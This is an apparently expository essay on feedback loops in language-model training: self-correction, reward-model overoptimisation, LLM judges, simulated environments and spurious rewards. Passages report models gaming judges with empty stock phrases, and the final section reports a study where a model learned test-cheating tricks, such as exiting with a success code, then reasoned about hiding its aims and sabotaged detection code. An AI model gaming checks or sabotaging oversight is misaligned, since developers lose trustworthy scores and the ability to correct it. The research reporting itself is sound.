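In the laundry experiments, a second network scored the robot's movements, using what it had learned about shirts from people's labels on earlier attempts. In many language model loops, the feedback also comes from a model, which may criticise an answer, score it, or write the web page that an agent reads next. Such text can look exactly like a test log or a customer's complaint, so its form doesn't show whether anything outside the two models affected it. What the feedback grounds the system in depends on what outside information enters the loop, and when.

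| Source of the response | Outside information | When it enters |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, rereading its answer | None beyond the task itself | Only in the model's earlier training |
| A learned reward model | People's choices between pairs of responses | Before anyone trains a system on its scores |
| An LLM judge | General knowledge, plus any record or reference answer it reads | In the judge's own training, and at scoring |
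| A judge with a rubric | A list of criteria | When someone writes the list |
| A model that plays a website or tool | Recordings of the real one | Before practice, and again if developers add real runs |
| A model that plays a user | A description of the user | When someone writes the description |

### Can a model correct itself?

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested models by having them answer a question, review their answer, and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. The models couldn't reliably tell their right answers from their wrong ones, and being asked to look for problems may have pushed them to change their answers.

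Earlier studies had reported gains, but their programs used the correct answers to decide when to stop. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the same questions. Random guessing on the questions it got wrong would have raised accuracy to about 88%, because each question has five options and two retries among the four untried ones would fix half the mistakes.

Tools can supply the missing information. In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT checked its answers with a search engine and then revised them. On one set of factual questions, exact matches rose from 51.8% to 62.0%, but only to 55.2% when the model wrote the evidence itself. The tool mattered less for maths, where the problem already contains the facts needed to solve it. Revising with a code interpreter raised accuracy from 72.5% to 78.2%, and revising without one still raised it to 77.0%.

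Newer models are better at correcting their own answers, though mainly on tasks that are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested several, including Gemini models that reason at length before answering. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard to do but easy to check. A second pass raised Mistral Large's score from 35% to 65% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only about one point, because it corrected 10.6% of its answers but changed 9.3% from right to wrong.

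The formula is in the prompt, so the model can check its answer against it directly. With an obscure chemistry question, the model can check its answer only against the knowledge that produced it. Stav and colleagues didn't compare a second pass with a majority vote among several attempts, so some of the gains may also come from the extra computation. Huang and colleagues had made that comparison for copies of a model that debated each other. Nine responses produced in a debate gave 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote among nine responses gave 88.2%.

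*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that in small models, including reasoning models, longer self-correction went with lower accuracy. Small models correct themselves more reliably with guidance from a larger model, according to *Beyond Output Critique* (2026). *AhaPro* (2026) cites earlier work in which telling a model where its error was helped it fix the error. Developers can also train a model to revise its answers by scoring the results. The model then gets no outside feedback during the task, but it learned to check its answers from feedback in training.

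### The score that keeps rising

A learned reward model predicts people's choices between responses by giving each response a score r. The usual formula for the probability that someone prefers response A to response B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If response A scores one point higher than response B, there is a 73% chance that a person will prefer A. Developers can then score millions of new responses without asking more people.

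Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a system optimises such a score too hard. Human judgments were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion weights stood in for people and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, then optimised a language model's responses against a small reward model and checked them with the large one.

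The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n sampling, where a program generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the large model's score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd).

R is the average "true" score, set to 0 for the original language model. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how much optimisation has changed the distribution of responses. If π is the new distribution and π₀ the original one, the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y drawn from π. The constant α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it. Both constants depend on the reward model's size and training data.

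The peak is at d = α/(2β). These are the values for α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen only for illustration:

| d | Responses to choose from (n) | True score R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | About 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | About 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | About 24 million | 0 |

Choosing the best of 22,000 responses is no better here than choosing the best of six. For reinforcement learning, the curve R(d) = d(α − β log d) peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to 60,000. Ordinary noise in the small model would only have slowed the rise in R, so the fall after the peak suggests a worse kind of Goodhart failure.

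*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on people's choices without a separate reward model. Dropping the reward model therefore doesn't remove overoptimization.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher true scores. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show how slowly comparisons help. In their model, the best possible gain grows roughly as

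√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation can't raise this limit, because the comparisons contain no more information about which responses are better. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises √log M by only 22%. Their experiments fit the formula well, but the "true" score again came from a model, this time one with 70 billion weights.

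Both experiments therefore measure how far a small model differs from a larger one. If people and the large model share a weakness, such as a preference for confident answers, that weakness counts as part of the true score.

### Judges that accept an empty answer

An LLM judge can grade answers that no simple rule could, such as a correct fraction written in words. The judge usually reads a question, a reference answer and the system's response, and replies yes or no. The reference answer brings outside information into the loop during scoring, but only if the judge uses it.

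*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on a judge model's verdicts whose responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Without anyone designing an attack, the model had learned to write stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one, and the judge kept accepting them.

They then tested a range of judges on ten empty responses of this kind, including single punctuation marks, using five sets of questions. The table compares the results with the judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a collection of ordinary answers that people had marked.

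| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Empty responses accepted, on average | Highest acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.15% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B | 94.45% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The highest false-positive rate is for a single combination of an empty response and a set of questions. Accuracy on ordinary answers predicted this rate poorly. Qwen2.5-72B matched GPT-4o on VerifyBench but accepted more than four times as many empty responses. A developer who checked Qwen only on ordinary mistakes would have expected few false positives, and training could then have pushed the system towards responses that Qwen wrongly accepted about 90% of the time.

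Leaving the question out of the judge's input cut Qwen's false positives on school maths from 87.6% to zero, possibly because the judge had been solving the problem itself and then approving its own solution. But on general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average false-positive rate for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge to 50.9% and raised it for a 7-billion-parameter one from 12.6% to 40.4%.

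Zhao and colleagues built Master-RM-7B by adding 20,000 responses to a judge's training data. Each response was cut off after its opening sentence and labelled as wrong. The test phrases weren't among these responses, so the judge had learned more than a list of phrases to reject. This fixes a known weakness, but training against the new judge might still uncover another.

### Judging what a web agent did

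Judging a web agent is harder, because the judge has to infer what happened on a site from the agent's actions and the final page. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared expert labels for 1,302 runs from five benchmarks with the verdicts of 12 LLM judges and the benchmarks' own rules. It measured precision, the share of accepted runs that had succeeded, and recall, the share of successful runs that were accepted.

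The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, had 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall. The rules had 83.8% precision but 55.9% recall. So for every 100 runs that the experts considered successful, the judge accepted 83 along with about 36 failures, and the rules accepted 56 along with about 11 failures.

Whether rules or a model judge is better depends on the use. Rules that reject 44 of every 100 successes make agents look worse than they are, but if three in ten of the runs a judge accepts are actually failures, training on its verdicts will reinforce a lot of bad behaviour. Experts don't always agree either. Two who labelled the same agent's runs agreed on 89.3% of them.

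The judge's precision also varied by benchmark, from 63.0% on VisualWebArena, whose tasks depend on images, to 94.6% on WorkArena, which tests work in business software. Judges were very poor at detecting side effects, such as an extra purchase. In one test, only about 7% of the runs that GPT-4o mini, a smaller judge, flagged for side effects had them.

### More detailed scoring

Developers can replace a single verdict with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge scores separately. For a buying agent, the criteria might be whether it chose the right cartridge, bought only one, and reported the price correctly. Each criterion adds information from whoever wrote it. A rubric that omits quantity has the same gap as a database query that doesn't check it, though a judge that is free to comment may still notice extra cartridges.

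Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, used a language model to score coding attempts on three criteria: whether they met the task's requirements, produced the expected output, and left no signs of errors in the logs. Given one successful and one failed attempt at the same task, the model preferred the successful one 75.2% to 76.4% of the time using a single criterion, and 78.3% using all three.

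They also changed how the judge gives a score. A language model assigns a probability to every possible grade, but a normal judge reports only the most likely one. Suppose the model gives one attempt a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another attempt a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5. A normal judge gives both a 4. The new method uses the average, Σ p(v)v over all grades v, so the scores are 4.4 and 4.1. This removes ties, but the judge can still prefer the wrong attempt, as it did in 23 of 100 repeats of one example.

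The method helps choose among several attempts. When GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, a randomly chosen attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time. The judge's choice succeeded 86.5% of the time, and a perfect checker's choice would have succeeded 92.1%. The judge therefore achieved a little over a third of the possible gain over random choice, and about a quarter on SWE-bench Verified.

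Judging the same attempt repeatedly raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5% after sixteen repeats, with most of the gain coming from the early ones. Averaging reduces random errors, but it doesn't help when the judge misreads a difficult log the same way every time.

In reinforcement learning, detailed scores can reward partial progress before an agent first succeeds. When Kwok and colleagues added their scores to the ordinary success reward for a simulated robot, its final success rate was 76%, compared with 69% without them. Scoring every step also gives the agent more chances to exploit the judge. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*, a survey by Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), reports that systems trained on step-by-step rewards have earned high scores with trivial patterns. It also reports that these rewards help less with creative writing than with code.

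### Practising on a website that a model writes

A model can also replace the whole environment. In Chen, Zhao and colleagues' *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), a system called DreamGym trains agents on web pages that a language model makes up as they go along. The researchers first trained this "experience model" on recorded runs from the original environment. Practice then works like this:

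1. The agent chooses an action, such as clicking a search result.
2. The experience model reads the task, the history and some similar past runs, and reasons about what the action would do.
3. It writes a text description of the next page. At the end of the task, it also gives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the agent from these rewards, and the experience model writes harder versions of tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

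The researchers then tested the agents in the original environments: WebShop (online shopping), ALFWorld (household tasks) and WebArena-Lite. These are the success rates for an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training | Original-environment steps used to train the agent | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded runs | 20,000 | 35.1% | 68.0% | 5.5% |
| Reinforcement learning in the original environment | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
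| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| DreamGym, then the original environment | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

The test doesn't use the experience model's own rewards, so the gains can't come only from learning to earn those rewards. On WebShop, practising on invented pages worked almost as well as practising on the original site, and adding a little practice on the original site worked better than either alone. The invented pages must have been accurate about much of what the agent needed to learn.

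The zero in the table is a little misleading because the experience model had itself learned from recorded runs, so the agent still received outside information indirectly. The results also don't show that the experience model can replace an environment nobody has recorded. The original environments are also replicas, so success in them doesn't prove that an agent can shop on a live site.

The WebArena result is weaker than it sounds. Chen and colleagues write that agents trained only in DreamGym succeeded on WebArena more than 30% of the time, but the rates in their results table are 9.1% to 14.5%. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks, so the rise from 6.1% to 9.1% is five more completed tasks.

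On an invented website, the same model writes the page and assigns the reward, so a mistake in the page can also make the reward wrong. Suppose a real shop rejects orders without a phone number, but no recording includes such an order. The experience model might write "order placed" and give a reward of 1, and an agent trained on this would learn to leave the number out. *Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs* (2025) proposes using model-written experience to add rare cases and stress tests, with regular runs in the real environment to correct for such errors.

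Models that simulate tools raise the same problem, and the survey of environments reports that they cost less than real tools but are less realistic. A common compromise is to let the agent query a saved copy of a real database, which can be out of date but won't return made-up records.

A simulated user can help an agent practise asking questions. For example, a developer might describe a user who owns an old printer but won't say which model it is unless asked, which gives the agent a reason to ask before it buys ink. But the simulated user's satisfaction is a prediction from text. Silver and Sutton suggested that a person could eat a cake and report on it. That report would depend on the cake, whereas a model playing the person can write an enthusiastic review without there being a cake at all.

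### When the judge makes the same mistakes

The best argument for LLM judges is that they have learned a lot about the world from text and can apply it to cases that no rule anticipated. The evidence supports this. On VerifyBench, a rule-based maths checker was right 67% of the time and GPT-4o about 94%. The GPT-4o judge of web agents also recognised many successes that the benchmarks' rules missed. In Gabor and colleagues' coding experiment, GPT-5 spotted cheating better than hidden tests did.

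A judge model may have learned the same falsehoods as the system it scores, which would make its feedback less informative. Suppose a system answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge marks them by working out each answer itself, also with 80% accuracy. If their mistakes are unrelated, the judge accepts 640 of the correct answers and at most 40 of the wrong ones, so an accepted answer is at least 94% likely to be correct. If they make the same mistakes, the judge accepts all 1,000 answers, and an accepted answer is still only 80% likely to be correct.

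A model that rereads its own work is close to the second case, which helps explain why GPT-4 got worse when it reviewed its maths. But the overlap between two different models clearly isn't complete. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model from another company, was the judge that improved on GPT-5.5's average result. It could also read the logs, and spotting an error message may be easier than avoiding the error.

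A judge from another company may not be independent, since both models may have learned from the same web pages. A judge can also fail without sharing the other model's errors. The judges that accepted a punctuation mark weren't misled by a false belief about maths, and a judge with perfect knowledge of the subject could still have that fault.

Developers can measure both problems if they repeatedly sample the system's answers during training, have people mark them, and count how many of the wrong ones the judge accepts.

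## What does a model learn when it is trained on a feedback loop?

Even if a judge marked every answer correctly, we wouldn't know what a model had learned from the marks. Some models score much higher at maths after training on marks that have nothing to do with their answers, so we can't assume that a model improves because correct answers get higher marks than wrong ones.

### Random marks

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open maths model from Alibaba, under several reward rules. They then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems on which it had scored 49.4% before training.

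| An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| It matches the correct answer | 29.1 |
| It matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| It matches an answer labelled as wrong | 24.1 |
| A simulated coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| It puts something in a box as the final answer | 13.8 |

Even when each answer had only a one in 1,000 chance of a random reward, the model's score eventually rose by 15 to 20 points. The score didn't change when no answer could earn a reward. Random rewards can't work just because most of the rewarded answers happen to be right, since most of the penalised answers would then be right too.

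When Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight other models, the effect depended heavily on the model. Qwen models often improved under uninformative rewards, but Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse. OLMo2-7B made large gains only when correct answers earned the reward. This suggests that the random rewards brought out something Qwen had already learned in pretraining.

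Training on a feedback loop can strengthen a habit the model already has. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and made up the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Rewarding answers by coin flip raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. Making each answer begin "Let's solve this using Python" produced much of the same gain without any training, raising the model's score to 64.4%, but it lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained to reason better should at least beat the untrained model with a standard prompt.

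It is less clear how random rewards strengthen a habit. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a safeguard that limits how far each round of training can change a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its starting value. Once the probability passes a limit, the training program ignores rewards that would push it further but still applies those that would push it back. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect with two tokens. One starts at 50% and has limits at 40% and 60%, so the corrections roughly balance. The other starts at 85% and has an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach. Only the lower limit applies, so the corrections all make an already likely token more likely.

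Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their training runs on the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and runs often improved without it and could get worse with it. Shao and colleagues had found that runs without clipping improved or got worse largely by chance, so the cause remains unsettled.

### Answers the model had already seen

Qwen may also have seen the test problems before. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. Its pretraining text probably included the MATH-500 problems and their solutions, so a reward that only makes the model more confident could help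 it recall them.

Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, with five or ten steps each. Exact matches were rare because the answers were long decimals, so they rewarded closeness instead. If a is the model's answer and b the correct one, the reward was

r = 1 − 0.5 min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

with a tiny constant added to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. Qwen improved steadily with this reward. With random rewards its training was unstable and brought no reliable gain, and when the researchers inverted the reward its performance collapsed. Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after their models' training data ended, point the same way. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, while the others changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

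Many of the wrong answers used to get that result were actually correct. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the labels and removed 16.4% of the data. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and some answers were correct but in an unexpected format. After this cleaning, training on wrong labels scored 9 points lower than training on correct ones and about the same as rewarding any answer in a box. Zhu and Kang also tried random whole numbers as the answer key, which rewards the same wrong answer every time instead of rewarding answers at random as a coin flip would, and the model ended up worse than before training.

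Real mistakes in an answer key also lower a model's accuracy. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a popular dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected errors in 372 of them. The five models they tested were 5% to 12% less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't be the whole explanation. They used random rewards to train a version of Llama that had learned from a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then training became unstable and the score fell sharply. The score also improved with clipping. But they report that both the original Llama and its teacher showed signs of having been trained on MATH-500, so this result doesn't rule out memorisation. A smaller Qwen maths model that may also have been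 trained on the test didn't make similar gains, which suggests that contamination isn't enough on its own.

Their alternative is that strong models have less to lose from random rewards. Suppose c of a model's n attempts at a question are correct. With accurate rewards, the correct attempts would receive multipliers adding up to c(n − c)/n. Random rewards reduce this total by the same amount on average:

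expected loss = c(n − c)/n.

With 16 attempts, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are correct. This may explain why training is steadier for a strong model, but it doesn't explain why the model improves, because the average total is zero in both cases.

Developers can learn more from a rising score if they repeat the training with random rewards as a control, as Shao and colleagues recommend. They can also use models whose training text is public. *Olmo 3* (2025) released a set of training problems after removing those that overlapped with the model's earlier training text. If random rewards improve the score on such problems nearly as much as real ones do, the content of the feedback probably isn't responsible for the gain.

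### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Accurate feedback could still do no more than make a model's better answers more common. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a question that a model answers correctly with probability p on each attempt, this is

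pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model can get better at pass@1 and worse at pass@256. Here is an invented example with two questions:

| Model | Success on question A | Success on question B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after training in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the original models overtook them when each had many. They concluded that the training they studied made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Copying solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, could widen that range.

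One reply is that a model given many attempts can get the right answer by guessing. If a problem's answer is one of 1,000 whole numbers, random guessing has a 23% chance of finding it in 256 tries. Yue and colleagues read some of the original models' solutions to hard problems and found sound reasoning in some of them. But when Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check the reasoning as well as the answer, the trained models stayed ahead of the original ones even with many attempts.

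Another reply is that the training was too short. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, reports that after over 2,000 training steps on a wider mix of tasks, a small model solved some problems that the original model had failed in every attempt. On fresh arithmetic problems, Wu and colleagues found that Qwen scored higher after training than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. But 16 attempts is far fewer than 256, and Llama didn't reach that level even with correct rewards.

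The quality of the feedback matters here too. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, the model trained on correct labels beat the alternatives, including the original model, by 4.6% to 16.6% on pass@k. The model trained on wrong labels beat the original only when each had a single attempt, and was up to 6.1% behind with more attempts. So the range of problems the model could solve grew with correct feedback and shrank with wrong feedback.

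I think the evidence now favours the view that this training can add abilities, though much of a typical gain is in reliability. Reliability is valuable in itself, because someone who asks an agent to fix an invoicing program wants a correct program on the first attempt and may not be able to recognise the one correct attempt among 256.

Training that makes an existing behavior more reliable could also satisfy Coelho Mollo and Millière's selection condition, if it strengthened an internal state because the information that state carried led to correct answers. Coin-flip rewards can't satisfy the condition. They made Qwen write more Python, but not because Python had produced the right answers.

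### What agents know about the places they work in

*Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to ground a language model by training it inside an environment. The model, Flan-T5 with 780 million weights, read text descriptions of a small grid world and chose commands such as "turn left". It earned a reward when it carried out an instruction, such as going to a red ball, and reinforcement learning used these rewards to update its weights.

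Carta and colleagues aimed for what they call functional grounding, in which a model's handling of symbols matches how the environment works well enough to predict and control it. Their model learned much faster than a network of the same design without language pretraining. It also coped fairly well when they changed the names of the objects, so it hadn't only memorised particular sentences. But they mainly measured whether it completed tasks, and an agent can complete a task without learning much about its surroundings.

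*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan et al., 2026) measures the two separately with a test called Task2Quiz. It uses 30 text games in which an agent walks through rooms, opens containers and picks things up. The agent first attempts tasks such as fetching a key from the floor of a canteen (224 tasks across all the games), which are meant to take it past every room and object it can reach. It then answers questions about where things are, how the rooms connect, which key fits which lock, and whether a door or box was locked (1,967 questions in all).

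| Agent | Tasks completed | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.75% | 50.23% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, full history in context | 63.84% | 54.25% |
| GLM-4.6, full history in context | 61.16% | 52.41% |
| Qwen3-32B, full history in context | 34.38% | 58.55% |
| Qwen3-32B with A-MEM, a memory program | 18.30% | 60.29% |

The agent with the best quiz score completed fewer than a fifth of the tasks. Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor guide to understanding, but the scoring makes the models hard to compare.

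Each question comes with a list of what the agent must have done to learn the answer. To know that the apple is in the kitchen, for example, it must have entered the kitchen. If it never did, the correct answer becomes "non-answerable", and the agent gets a point for saying so. This avoids penalising an agent for something it had no chance to see. The answer key therefore depends on what each agent did, and an agent that explores less gets more questions whose correct answer is "non-answerable".

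If a quiz about a game gives credit for recognising unanswerable questions, an agent that knows much less about the game can get the higher score. Suppose two agents take a quiz of 100 questions. The first explores widely enough to make 80 of them answerable. It gets 45 of those right and recognises 10 of the other 20 as unanswerable, so it scores 55. The second explores so little that only 40 are answerable. It gets 15 of those right and recognises 50 of the other 60 as unanswerable, so it scores 65.

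These numbers are invented, but something similar may have helped Qwen. Its biggest lead over GPT-5.1 was on questions about how rooms connect, where it scored 69.87% against 51.66%. Liu and colleagues report that agents often got such questions right by answering "non-answerable", because they hadn't visited the rooms. It is useful for an agent to recognise what it doesn't know, but that isn't the same as knowing how the rooms connect.

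So the result doesn't show that Qwen understood the games better, or that GPT-5.1 succeeded without understanding them. It also can't show what training on a feedback loop teaches, because these models weren't trained in the games and got feedback only at run time.

The low scores on locked and closed objects are more informative. GPT-5.1 got 35.93% of these questions right, and DeepSeek got 27.58%. An agent has to try opening a box to find out that it is locked, and it has no reason to try if the key it wants is on the canteen floor. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents explore too little because their developers optimise them to finish tasks in few steps. Their experiment doesn't test that explanation, but a reward for finishing gives an agent no credit for finding out what is in other rooms.

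### Looking inside the model

A quiz tests only what a model can put into words, but researchers can also examine its internal activity to see what it tracks. They have found internal links between words and the world a text describes, even in models trained without a feedback loop. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small networks from scratch on transcripts of conversations with children, which included notes on what was happening, such as a child taking a book. They gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so the network had no built-in sign that "book" in a note and "book" in speech belonged together.

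They then measured how much a matching note helped the network predict the spoken word:

gain = average of log [P(word given the matching note) / P(word given a different note)].

The gain became positive during ordinary next-token training. Some parts of the network, mostly in its middle layers, learned to carry information from the note to the point where the network had to predict the spoken word. Similar links formed when the researchers replaced the notes with images. This shows that prediction alone can connect a word to a record of a scene, though Harnad would want the network to act on books as well.

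Programs allow a stricter test because a researcher can calculate the exact state after each command. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a model on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each program came with examples of the grid before and after it ran, but the model never saw the states in between. The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict the robot's current state from the model's internal activity while the model wrote a program. The probe became more accurate as the model learned to write correct programs.

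The probe might have read only the commands from the model's activity and then calculated where they would take the robot. To check this, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of commands, for example so that "turn left" meant turning right, and trained new probes to find the resulting states. If the model stored only the commands, the new probes should have done about as well as the original. They did worse, which suggests that the model was tracking what the commands really did.

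Meta trained its Code World Model (2025), which has 32 billion weights, directly on intermediate states, using records of running Python programs that list the values of the variables after each line. These records give the model much more to learn from than a single pass or fail. Meta also trained it on records of agents working in software environments, and later with reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics. Given the invoicing program, such a model could predict line by line how many days the program will give February. Like DreamGym's invented pages, though, its predictions can be wrong.

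Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the rule behind the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated orbits of planets. It predicted the planets' next positions very well. The researchers then trained it further, on a small amount of data, to give the force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to

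m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The network's forces didn't follow this law. When the researchers looked for a formula that fitted its outputs, they got a nonsensical one, and it changed depending on which solar systems they used.

Jin and Rinard's result is consistent with this. The next command in a robot program depends on where the robot is, so tracking its position helps the model predict the text. But a network can easily predict a planet's next position from its recent positions without representing force. Similarly, Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on legal moves in the board game Othello tended to treat different boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves. Training on a record seems to teach a model whatever helps it predict the record, which may not include the whole rule that produced it.

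### What a model learns from cheating

Training can also teach more than a developer intended. Coding agents cheat on tests at very different rates, depending on the model and the task. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) examined whether learning to cheat changes a model in other ways. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because these methods worked on them. One method was to make the program exit with a success code before the tests could fail it.

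The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour on unrelated tests got worse at about the same time. In about half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Training had rewarded neither behaviour. The researchers had deliberately introduced the cheating methods and picked tasks with known flaws, so we can't use these rates to estimate how often ordinary training produces such behaviour. But the results show that training with a flawed checker can affect a model's behaviour beyond the task being scored.

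Agents may also come to investigate the checker itself. METR reported in August 2026 that agents in an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scorer worked.

Ordinary safety training only partly corrected the behaviour of Anthropic's model. After the researchers rewarded good behaviour in chat conversations, the model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. Training on a wider variety of situations worked better, as did preventing the cheating in the first place, for example by penalising it.

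Changing the instructions also worked. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. A possible explanation is that the model no longer learned to associate cheating with breaking the rules, so rewarding it for cheating didn't encourage other kinds of rule-breaking. The faulty tests rewarded the same cheating with or without the new instruction, so the score alone didn't determine what the model learned.
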